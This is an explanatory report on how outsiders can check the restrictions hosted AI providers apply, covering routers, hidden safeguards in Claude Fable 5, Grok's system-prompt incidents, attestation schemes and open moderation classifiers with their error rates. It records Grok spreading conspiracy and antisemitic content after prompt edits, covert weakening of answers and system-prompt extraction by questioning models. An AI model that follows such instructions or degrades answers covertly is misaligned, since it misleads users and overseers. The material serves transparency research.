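# Checking which usage policies and filters a hosted AI model enforces

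## What restricts a hosted model and what users can see of it

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on a company's computers. People reach it over the internet, through an app such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send messages to the model and receive its answers. The company that runs the service is the provider, whether or not it made the model. Most providers publish a usage policy, written rules on what people may do with the model, and enforce it partly through filters. A filter is any component that blocks, changes or redirects a request or an answer because of its content.

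Users can read the provider's policy and the model's answers, but they see much less of what happens in between and mostly have to take the provider's word for it. To check this, outsiders need to find out whether the provider applied the restrictions it declares and whether it applied any it does not declare. They can use signed copies of the model's instructions, published filters, hardware that reports which code it is running, cryptographic proofs or testing. Which of these helps depends on where in the service a restriction acts.

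### From the message to the answer

Providers treat accounts differently, so a restriction can apply before any software reads the message. OpenAI approves particular people, organisations and projects to use its most capable cybersecurity models, and its developer documentation page *Cybersecurity checks* makes clear that knowing a model's name is not enough to use it. If suspicious activity in a customer's traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access, and further requests return the error code "cyber_policy". The suspension can apply to a single end user if the developer has given each one an identifier, and otherwise to the whole organisation. The customer can see the error code and can appeal, but the documentation gives no figure for the threshold.

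Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also applies different restrictions to different customers of the same model. In its June 2026 launch post, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. The public gets Fable 5, while a small group of vetted partners gets Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted.

Next the message may pass through an input classifier, a separate model that labels requests as allowed or disallowed. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic tuned them cautiously, said they would flag some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two models, a flagged request in the app goes to an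 older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice naming the model that answered. In the API the request fails by default, and the response includes a category such as "cyber" or "bio", so the developer learns which subject triggered the classifier but not exactly which requests on that subject are disallowed.

A router decides which model answers a given message. Providers use routers to save money and time by sending easy questions to fast models and hard ones to slower models, but routers can also serve as filters. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its coding tool, Codex, rerouted some requests that the company's monitors associated with hacking to a weaker model. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted an OpenAI statement that notices of the rerouting were still only planned. By the end of April, according to the developer Daniel Vaughan's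 blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), Codex displayed a notice, and the logs of API responses showed which model had answered. Repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to the weaker model.

Whichever model receives the message also receives a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's words and that the user usually cannot see. System prompts can contain safety rules. Anthropic's tests found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had weaknesses in child safety. Anthropic reported that it had largely addressed these problems by editing the system prompt of its app, claude.ai, while it worked on a fix in training. Developers who call the models through the API do not get that prompt, so part of the protection comes from the app rather than the model.

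The model may also receive text about the user. In May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier conversations. ChatGPT can draw on these notes later if it detects a serious risk of self-harm or violence, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the notes an average score of 4.34 out of 5 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations, so some presumably contain mistakes. The announcement describes no way for users to read or correct the notes.

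Training puts restrictions into the model itself. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing passwords, and trains its chat models to decline the unsafe part of a request while answering the rest. Users see these refusals as ordinary prose, with no code or label to mark them, and an answer limited by caution may look the same as one limited by a lack of knowledge.

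Providers can also alter a model while it runs. They can use a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its output towards or away from some behaviour. They can also use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights, often called an adapter, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The provider can switch an adapter on for some requests and off for others. The user's screen can look the same, including the model's name, even though the model answers differently.

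The output classifier comes last and examines the answer as the model produces it. In Anthropic's API, a stopped answer ends with the stop reason "refusal", as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains. This can happen after part of the text has arrived, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard that partial text. Users of a developer's app then see whatever the developer chooses to show.

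### The ChatGPT router, September 2025

OpenAI had announced part of this in advance. In its blog post *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), the company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI would do this whichever model the user had picked, because reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

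In late September users noticed that much milder messages were being sent to a different model. The most detailed account is *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by the pseudonymous user Lex (2025), who examined 48 exchanges and the technical data that accompanied the answers. Three fields in that data showed that an automatic switcher was on, that it had overridden the normal choice of model, and that the reply came from "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented. The messages that triggered the switch included a friendly remark and a question about the chatbot's persona. The ordinary GPT-5 answered when Lex asked for a summary of the last reply, but the safety model answered when the request also included a compliment and the persona's name.

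The technical data is good evidence that switching happened, since it came from OpenAI's own service. The evidence about what triggered it is much weaker, because it comes from one person talking to one long-running persona, the two summary requests came at different points in the conversation, and Lex used another language model to sort the data.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, soon confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router, in a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025). He said that it routed messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" one at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that this trigger was broader than acute distress and that users got no notification. It also reported that users had found a second unannounced model, apparently for requests that might involve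 illegal activity. Paying subscribers were angry that they could not turn the routing off, and one, quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, called the model menu "basically UI theater".

Telling users which model answered only when they ask is a poor substitute for notifying them of a switch. Users have to suspect a switch before they ask, and the router may send their question to a different model from the one that wrote the previous answer. In Lex's data, questions about the chatbot's own nature appear to have been among the triggers for switching.

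On 3 October OpenAI switched to sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model it had trained to handle distress better, if the user had chosen a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT would still name the model when asked. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, so nobody can now repeat Lex's test on the same models.

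### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the launch post, it listed the three groups of classifiers described above and promised to tell users whenever one of them sent a request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the 319-page system card. It concerned "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips.

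Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) copied it at the time. In it, Anthropic wrote that this safeguard, unlike the others, "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering rather than hand over to another model, but Anthropic would make its answers less useful through methods such as changing the prompt, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), preserves a further sentence in which Anthropic promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully" while the safeguards were active. That promise is hard to reconcile with safeguards meant to make responses less helpful.

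The objections began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a report for the business magazine Fortune, collected several. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his research in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote of "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected instead that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, a complaint that would apply equally to a visible restriction.

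Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed to stop hiding it. By 10 June it had announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and it apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026) reproduced a longer statement from Anthropic's developer account that explained the secrecy. Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one could be narrower and would let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives.

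Anthropic gave separate reasons for having the restriction at all. In the system card, it cited the danger of speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and noted that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. A spokesperson later added a national security reason, saying the company did not want to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the source for the spokesperson's statement, wrongly describes the first version of the restriction as a silent switch to a less capable model. Anthropic's original wording ruled out such a switch, so a user who confirmed that Fable 5 had answered still would not have known whether Anthropic had weakened it.

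The 0.03% estimate was Anthropic's own forecast, and outsiders could not test it because the affected requests looked like all the others. It also counts only the requests that the safeguards would change, but any researcher who got a disappointing answer about training a model now had reason to wonder whether the safeguards had changed it, even though Anthropic had left the great majority of these answers alone.

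On 11 June Anthropic published a revised system card with a changelog that records the replacement. The revised card still briefly describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Anthropic says early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model, but it found no increase in apparent distress in the version it launched. Interfering with a running model can evidently leave detectable signs in its output, but Anthropic was looking for them with access to the model's internals, which its customers do not have.

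Developers now see a refusal with the category "frontier_llm", and Anthropic warns in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. When it reversed course, the company told Fortune that users might run into more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Some of the people who had asked for visibility probably had more of their harmless requests refused as a result.

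### Presence claims and absence claims

A presence claim is a claim that a provider applied a declared restriction to a given answer. An absence claim is a claim that the provider applied no undeclared restriction to that answer. A school that buys a chatbot with a filter for violent content needs a presence claim, because it wants to know that the filter was running when a pupil typed a question. A researcher who relies on a model to check a calculation needs an absence claim.

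A trustworthy record that a known component ran on a message is enough to show that the component was present. Showing that a restriction was absent requires a list of everything that acted on the message and a reason to believe the list is complete. Restrictions can enter at any stage from the account check to the output classifier, and those introduced through the system prompt, notes on earlier conversations, training or changes at run time may leave no sign in the answer.

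In the ChatGPT case, the declared restriction was that messages from users in acute distress would go to a reasoning model. Proof that every such message did so would have shown that this restriction was in place. It would not have answered the people complaining, who were not in distress and wanted to know why something other than the declared restriction was acting on their messages.

Fable 5 is a slightly less clear case. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard deep in the system card, so it was a declared restriction in a general sense, and nobody doubted that it existed. But Anthropic did not disclose whether it had acted on any particular answer, so a developer looking at an ordinary reply could not establish that the safeguard had left it alone. Here too, the dispute was over a claim of absence, and the correction did not resolve it. Anthropic now promises that users will see the fallback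 "every time it happens", which implies that the safeguard did not affect any answer without a notice. That may well be true, but users still have only Anthropic's word for it.

### Who might misstate a restriction

A provider can give users a wrong or incomplete account of a model's restrictions without lying. OpenAI's description of its router didn't cover everything the router did, and Anthropic's launch post accurately described three groups of classifiers but omitted a fourth safeguard. Companies also change their services often, so a correct description may be out of date within two months.

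A single employee can make an honest company's statement about its model false by editing a prompt or a setting without approval. xAI attributed one of the 2025 incidents involving its chatbot Grok to an edit of this kind. Internal review and access controls can stop such edits, but they give no assurance to a customer who distrusts the company's management.

Many people use a model through an intermediary that resells access to it or builds an app on it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to Claude, and its documentation shows a blocked request coming back with Anthropic's refusal category and a sentence of explanation. A less careful reseller could drop the refusal category, add its own system prompt or answer with a cheaper model. Even an honest app developer may unintentionally hide a restriction. Anthropic lets developers write code that retries a refused request on another model.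 The user then gets a normal-looking answer from a model they did not choose, and only the developer is notified of the refusal.

### Some terms from cryptography and hardware

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. Two people can confirm over the phone that they hold the same fifty-page contract by reading out its hash, which is one line of characters.

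A digital signature lets anyone with the public key confirm that the holder of the matching secret key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the file's contents are true.

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret file without revealing it. It is usually a hash of the file together with a random number. The random number stops people from finding the contents by guesswork. Once the owner reveals the file and the number, anyone can recompute the value and see whether the file was replaced.

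An append-only log is a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot alter existing ones without being detected. The log's current hash depends on every earlier entry, so if the operator changes one, the log no longer matches the hashes that other people have kept.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates running code and its data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. It is like a safe-deposit box, which the bank cannot open without the customer's key even though the bank owns the vault.

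When a TEE loads a program, it records a hash of the code, called the measurement. The measurement shows which code was loaded, but not whether it works.

Remote attestation sends the measurement to someone elsewhere in a statement signed by the hardware or the cloud platform. The recipient checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the code the provider claims to be running. The recipient can then rely on the measurement without inspecting the machine, provided they trust the signer.

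## Publishing and signing system prompts

The system prompt is the easiest of a hosted model's restrictions to disclose because it is ordinary text. To let outsiders check it, a provider can publish the prompt, hash and sign it, enter the hash in an append-only log, and attach to each answer a signed record of the system prompt used to produce it.

Publishing a system prompt lets anyone check it for instructions to avoid a subject or favour the company's owner, but readers still have to trust that the published text is the one in use. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that ordinary company law covers this problem, and that regulators, investors and customers punish an outright lie more harshly than silence. It also calls for laws that protect whistleblowers. This is a fair answer where a company's leaders intend to deceive, but it does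 less to address a company that forgets to update the page, or an employee who edits the live prompt without telling anyone.

Signing a system prompt ties it to whoever holds the secret key. A customer who gets the prompt through a reseller can confirm that it came from the provider, and the provider cannot disown it later. Signing can also protect a provider from its own staff, if the software that loads prompts rejects any without a valid signature. But a signature stays valid after the provider replaces the prompt, and a provider can sign one prompt for the public and run another.

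The log also records past prompts, so the provider cannot quietly replace one after a complaint. But it contains only what the provider enters, so the provider could still deploy a prompt without logging it.

A provider can help users detect unpublished system prompts by attaching a signed hash of the prompt to each answer. Users can look up the hash among the published entries, and if there is no match, the prompt used for that answer was not published. For this to work, the hash has to cover the rendered prompt, which is the full text the model receives after the provider's software has filled in variables such as the date. Users still have to trust the signer that the model received that text.

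### Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case of a provider that took the first step without the other three. In February 2025, users read Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open to them, and found a new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that the xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin blamed a new employee who had come from OpenAI. He said xAI had reverted the change once people pointed it out. His claim that "the system is working as it should" had some merit, since users had caught the change by reading the prompt.

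The next edit, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when people asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of HBO's streaming service. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

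The prompts xAI published on GitHub revealed little about what had happened. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* described them as mostly technical instructions, with no sign of political influence. This was to be expected, because xAI had already restored the earlier prompt. The only known wording of the offending instruction came from Grok. The AI Futures Project's essay reproduced it but warned that Grok might have made it up. The essay also mentioned a suggestion that the text had entered through a peripheral tool, in which case the published prompt would not have contained it.

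In July the repository proved misleading. After Grok posted antisemitic replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler", Willison (2026) looked for the cause in the published files. His best guess was a pair of instructions to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI later reported that its engineers had run experiments on the prompt, including ablations (removing parts to see what changes), and had traced the behaviour to three different lines, which Willison (2025) quoted. One of them was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts.

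xAI's explanation was that an update had brought a set of abandoned instructions back into use. They stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carried a further detail from xAI's apology, that the fault lay in a "code path upstream" of the bot and not in the language model.

Willison noted that xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and urged the company to make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would have been an improvement, but it might not have caught this fault, because the abandoned instructions seem to have come in through the surrounding software rather than through an edit to a prompt file. To be sure of recording them, xAI would have had to capture the text just before it reached the model.

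xAI did sometimes update the repository promptly. A few days later it posted two changes to the prompts of its new model, Grok 4, which had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In one of the new lines, xAI told the model to rely on its own analysis instead. But a reader who saw these changes could not tell whether others were missing.

### What xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI publish now

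The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that only xAI and Anthropic publish the system prompts of their deployed models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the index publish none.

xAI's repository includes prompts for Grok 3, for Grok 4 on its website and on X, for the bot that replies to posts and for the feature that explains them. It also has the text that xAI places in front of requests to Grok models in its API, which is more than Anthropic offers. But xAI had last updated the repository in December 2025. Either the prompts had stayed the same for half a year or nobody had copied the changes across, and an outsider cannot tell which. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, so he had apparently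 stopped counting xAI.

Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, and lists dated versions for some models. According to *System prompts*, the page that introduces them, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which some chats use when web search is off. Chats with web search on use other versions that Anthropic does not publish, so a user who turns on web search cannot compare the published prompt with the one in use. Changes to the published prompts do not apply to the API.

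Anthropic also leaves out the tool descriptions, the text describing what the model's search or file tools do and when to use them. Willison reported this in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found that it was still true of the 2026 updates. The omission matters more when a company loads many tools. AI World compared providers' prompts in 2026 and found that Anthropic and OpenAI load many tools and tool instructions into an ordinary chat, while Grok's prompts are minimal. A company could put an instruction not to look something up in a tool description as easily as in the core prompt.

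In August 2026 Willison quoted a passage from the system prompt for Claude Opus 5 about the US export controls that had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models that June. Claude is to confirm the facts if asked, and otherwise to treat the controls like any other political topic, without sharing personal opinions. Because Anthropic publishes the prompt, readers can judge whether this is a fair way for a company to have its product discuss the company's own dispute with the government.

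Willison also had a coding assistant turn Anthropic's page into a Git repository, which records changes to files, so that he could compare versions. He gave the entries fake dates to make the history browsable, and said so. Dates in a Git repository are easy to fake, which is a reason not to treat them, including those in xAI's repository, as independent evidence of when a prompt was in force.

OpenAI publishes no system prompt for ChatGPT. Users can see more of the prompts in coding tools, which run partly on their own machines. Willison has quoted OpenAI's base instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which forbid the model to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. He has also pointed to prompt files that Codex inserts automatically at the end of a turn. Mistral released its coding tool, Vibe, with the main prompts in readable files.

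Outsiders try to get models to repeat system prompts that are unpublished. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for the prompt in several ways and got the same text each time, which made him fairly confident that it was real. Consistent answers make it unlikely that the model invented the text, but the real prompt could still have told it to recite a decoy.

Developers who write their own system prompt may not know everything the model receives either. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 through the API for the current date, with a system prompt that contained only an instruction to speak French. The model gave the correct date in French, so OpenAI must have supplied the date in text he could not see. Another user extracted what looked like the hidden text, which included a default wordiness of 3 out of 10. Willison could not confirm the extract, but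 GPT-5 described the same setting when he asked about it.

### Templates and rendered prompts

A published prompt is often a template with gaps and conditions that software resolves for each conversation, so one file can produce several different prompts. In the part of Grok's prompt that the AI Futures Project reproduced, a line about searching the web appears only if a variable has not disabled search, and a passage about earlier conversations appears only if memory is on.

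Variables can also carry text. Suppose a template ends with a variable for notices, which the provider normally leaves empty. If somebody fills it with an instruction to avoid a subject, the model receives that instruction, but the template file keeps the same hash, its signature still verifies, and the log shows no change.

Outsiders who inspect only the template would miss such an instruction, so the provider has to sign the rendered prompt, not just the template.

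Signing rendered prompts is more work than signing templates. A template may change a few times a year, but the rendered version can differ for every user and every day, so the provider needs a new signature for each conversation or even each answer. The provider also cannot put the rendered text in a public log if it includes a person's location or notes on their earlier chats. It could instead publish the template and privately give each user the values that went into it. The user would fill in the template, hash the result and compare it with the signed hash. If the provider had inserted anything else, the hashes would differ.

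Some providers will want to hide part of the text even from the user, for example a list of dangerous techniques that the model must not explain. The AI Futures Project would accept such redactions if the company justified them and explained why outsiders should trust them, for instance because independent experts had read the hidden passage. Users would then rely on those experts to vouch for the passage, and could not recompute the hash themselves.

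### How AEX binds an answer to a request

*AEX* (Guan, March 2026), short for "attestation extension", proposes a way to attach such signatures to existing APIs. It was partly a response to a study of unofficial resellers whose models did not behave as advertised. AEX keeps the API response's usual format and adds one field containing a set of hashes and a signature. The signer, called the issuer, may be the provider or a gateway, a server that passes messages between customers and the provider.

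The first hash is the request commitment. The customer's software, the client, chooses whether the hash covers the whole request, everything except certain named fields, or only certain named fields. In the last case, the hash also records which of the named fields were absent, so that nobody can add one unnoticed along the way. The software puts the chosen parts into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't affect the hash. It then hashes them, together with a random number if the client has supplied one to make the contents harder to guess.

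The optional effective-request commitment applies the same formula, with the same choice of fields and random number, to the request after any permitted changes. A provider could use it to cover the rendered prompt if it treated everything it adds as part of the effective request.

Signed rewriting receipts link the two commitments. Each intermediary that changes the request signs a receipt containing the request's hash before and after the change. The "before" hash on each receipt must equal the "after" hash on the previous one, and the chain must run from the request commitment to the effective-request commitment. The client can then see who changed the request and in what order.

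The answer needs a hash too. For an answer that arrives in one piece, AEX simply hashes the response. Most chat services stream their answers in small chunks, and for these Guan uses a hash chain. Leaving out some fixed labels, and writing r for the request commitment, e for the effective-request commitment (or r again if there is none) and | for joining two values, the calculation is:

- chain(0) = hash(r | e)
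- H(i) = hash(i | chunk i)
- chain(i) = hash(chain(i−1) | H(i))

The value after the last chunk is the output commitment. If anyone alters, drops, adds or reorders a chunk, every later value changes and the final value no longer matches the one the issuer signed. If the stream breaks off early, the final signed record is missing, so the client knows the answer is incomplete.

For example, a customer's app sends the question "How much ibuprofen can I take?" through a gateway, with the whole request bound. The gateway adds the policy sentence "Do not recommend doses" and signs a receipt. A is the hash of the original request, and B is the hash of the request with the added sentence.

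| Value | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Request commitment | A | A |
| Effective-request commitment | A, or none | B |
| Gateway's receipt | none | from A to B |
| Start of the stream chain | hash of A and A | hash of A and B |
| Hash of each chunk | depends on the chunk and its position | the same, if the chunk is the same |
| Final value, streamed answer | C | D, even if every chunk is the same |
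| Output commitment, answer in one piece | E | E, if the response is the same |

The customer can calculate A from the original request, and so can tell from the receipt that the gateway changed something, but not what it changed. To confirm that this sentence was the only change, the customer needs the gateway's wording and its exact position to rebuild the request and check whether it hashes to B. If the customer had chosen to bind only the model's name and not the messages, the effective request would hash to A with or without the sentence.

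If the gateway adds the sentence without a receipt and the provider signs the answer, the provider will calculate the request commitment from the altered request and get B. The customer expects A and will see a mismatch. But if the gateway is itself the trusted issuer and is dishonest, it can sign A without disclosing the added sentence, and every check will pass. Guan acknowledges that a signature from a malicious issuer proves only that this issuer signed.

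AEX handles output filters similarly. A gateway that removes part of an answer can include the original issuer's receipt, which contains the hash of the original answer, and then add its own receipt for the change. The customer learns that the answer passed through a filter and who ran the filter, but does not see the original or learn whether the cut was justified.

Checking seems to add little delay. In Guan's prototype, the gateway took a median of about 0.5 milliseconds to verify a simple answer and about 1.5 milliseconds to verify a streamed answer that an intermediary had rewritten. All 100 measured runs succeeded. However, they used a single computer and a simple simulator in place of a language model, so they show that the protocol can work but are weak evidence of how it would perform at a large provider.

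Guan also says that AEX is not meant to prove the absence of hidden prompts, hidden retrieval (documents fetched and given to the model unseen) or hidden policy systems. Nor is it meant to prove which model weights ran or whether a permitted rewrite was reasonable. AEX can support the claim that specific text was added to a request, for example that an honest gateway added its declared policy sentence, but it can't show that nothing else was added, because the provider can add another sentence after the last hash.

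### Signed enforcement receipts

AEX records what happened to the text of a request. A customer may also want a record of the filter's decision. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a format for one. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. The August 2026 version is a work in progress and expires in February 2027 unless a newer draft replaces it.

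The issuer signs a small file, called a receipt, for each request. It contains a hash of the request as the caller sent it, the name of the model, a list of the policies applied, the time and the outcome. The outcome is "ALLOWED" if the request went on to the model provider, "BLOCKED" if it did not, and "SUPPRESSED" if the issuer stopped it because it had detected a runaway loop. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the receipt offline, and anyone who also has the original request can check that the hash matches. A school could use these receipts as evidence that its filter's operator had recorded a decision on a pupil's question.

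The issuer chooses both the policy names and the time, so a valid receipt proves only that the issuer signed those values. Chueayen notes that proving when a receipt existed requires something more, such as an append-only log that a third party watches, and that proving which model ran requires evidence from the hardware platform. The issuer can also leave a decision out of the sequence, even if it links its receipts together. Finding the gap requires comparing the receipts with a record that the issuer did not make, such as the customer's own list of requests.

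The format also records nothing after the decision to send the request. It has no outcome for an answer that a filter cut short, and no field for a hash of the answer. If Anthropic had issued such receipts for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they could have accurately marked a request "ALLOWED" even when the company had deliberately weakened the answer.

### What a signature proves

A signature on a system prompt is useful in a dispute because it establishes who vouched for the text and what the text said. If a former employee later produces a different prompt from the same week, the company cannot claim that its published version was a draft or a forgery.

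The signature does not prove that the model received the text. The software that signs the prompt may be separate from the software that sends it to the model, and Grok's abandoned instructions show how the live prompt can unintentionally come to differ from the published one. A provider can link the signed prompt to the model's input by assembling the prompt inside attested hardware.

A model may not obey the prompt it receives, and some of its behaviour may have other causes. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) described tests from April 2025 in which Grok, which had once named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, no longer did so. xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control on the output, and when someone asked xAI to be open about those controls too, Babuschkin replied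 "Good point". The tests did not identify the cause, and neither would a signed copy of an unchanged prompt.

A prompt's effect also depends on the model. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July, the programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, doubted that a prompt update could fully explain them, because a small change of wording does not make other companies' models produce racist text. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) warn in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that regulators may confuse what a developer wrote with how the system performs if they treat system prompts as the main evidence of safety. Checking whether a model follows its signed instructions requires testing its answers.

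## Open moderation classifiers and filters kept secret

Moderation classifiers, the models that screen requests and answers, are easier to check than system prompts because each returns a verdict that two people can compare. Some developers let anyone download a classifier's weights, the numbers produced by training. If a provider uses one of these open classifiers, a user can run a copy on the same message and see whether the verdicts match. If the service blocked the message but the copy allows it, either the user's setup differs from the provider's or something else blocked the message.

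A user needs an error code or refusal category to know that a refusal came from a filter, since a refusal in ordinary prose may have come from the main model.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard sort messages into categories that their developers chose before training. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* names Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model. It dates from April 2025, has 12 billion parameters, and handles text and images. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, it labels content safe or unsafe and lists any categories the content violates. Qwen3Guard, also from 2025, comes in sizes up to 8 billion parameters and has a label between safe and unsafe for controversial content.

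Developers train classifiers like these on thousands of examples labeled according to a policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier never receives the policy itself and has to infer it from the examples. So a provider's published policy may not match what its classifier has learned.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, takes a written policy and the content to be checked as input each time it runs. The developer supplies both, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. Developers can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. If the provider publishes its policy, users can run the model with exactly the same policy text.

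Classifiers with fixed categories and those that accept custom ones overlap somewhat. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists Llama Guard 4 as not accepting custom categories, but *OwlSight* (2026) added its own criteria to Llama Guard's official template as an extra category. *OwlSight* found no way to do this in Qwen3Guard and used that model's categories unchanged.

Users cannot reproduce ChatGPT's filtering decisions by running gpt-oss-safeguard, because OpenAI's own services use a related but unreleased model called Safety Reasoner. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compared the models on several policies at once. Safety Reasoner got every label right for 52.2% of the test inputs, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so for 46.3%.

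### How accurate the open classifiers are

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, ran three open classifiers on 13 public datasets and averaged the results. Granite Guardian is IBM's classifier.

| Classifier | Correct verdicts | Disallowed messages missed | Allowed messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 49% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 46% | 7% |
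| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 59% | 10% |

Several of the datasets contain attacks, such as instructions hidden in documents, that differ from ordinary harmful requests and probably account for some of the misses. In *AdaGuard* (2026), where each example came with its own written policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 score of 90.5 out of 100. F1 combines the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The same model scored 82.9 and 79.9 in OpenAI's tests on two older datasets.

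The main figures for Llama Guard 4 come from Meta's in-house test of answers rather than requests. In the figures as reproduced by NVIDIA, it caught 69% of unsafe English answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. It caught 43% of unsafe answers in other languages.

With error rates like these, a school that sees a violent message get through cannot conclude that its filter was off. If the school reruns the message through its copy of the classifier and the copy also allows it, the classifier's error is enough to explain why the message got through.

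### What the provider has to disclose

To reproduce the provider's verdicts, a user needs more than the classifier's name:

- The weights, down to the exact revision, because developers can update files without renaming the model. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a study of whether filters respect users' permissions, gives the revision of the Qwen3Guard model it tested as "6ec42827da0c".
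- The numerical precision, software and hardware. Many operators store weights as shorter, less exact numbers to save memory. OwlSight reports that it ran its classifiers with version 0.13.0 of the program vLLM on one Nvidia H200 chip.
- The prompt template, the text that surrounds the message. Mozilla.ai's software for running gpt-oss-safeguard adds an instruction to end with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE", as its documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains. A user who supplied only the policy would be giving the model a different prompt.
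- The policy text or list of categories, in the original order. *LPG* (2026) shuffled the rules given to DynaGuard-8B, another classifier that reads policies, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.
- The threshold or mode. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that the probability of the first word-piece in the classifier's output can serve as an "unsafe" score. The operator then chooses the score at which to block a message.
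- What the filter reads. It may check the user's message, the model's answer, images or the whole conversation. Meta's instructions for Llama Guard 2 give separate prompts for requests and answers, and say to leave the answer out when checking the request.
- For a classifier that reasons before it decides, the reasoning effort and any random sampling settings. gpt-oss-safeguard has low, medium and high effort.

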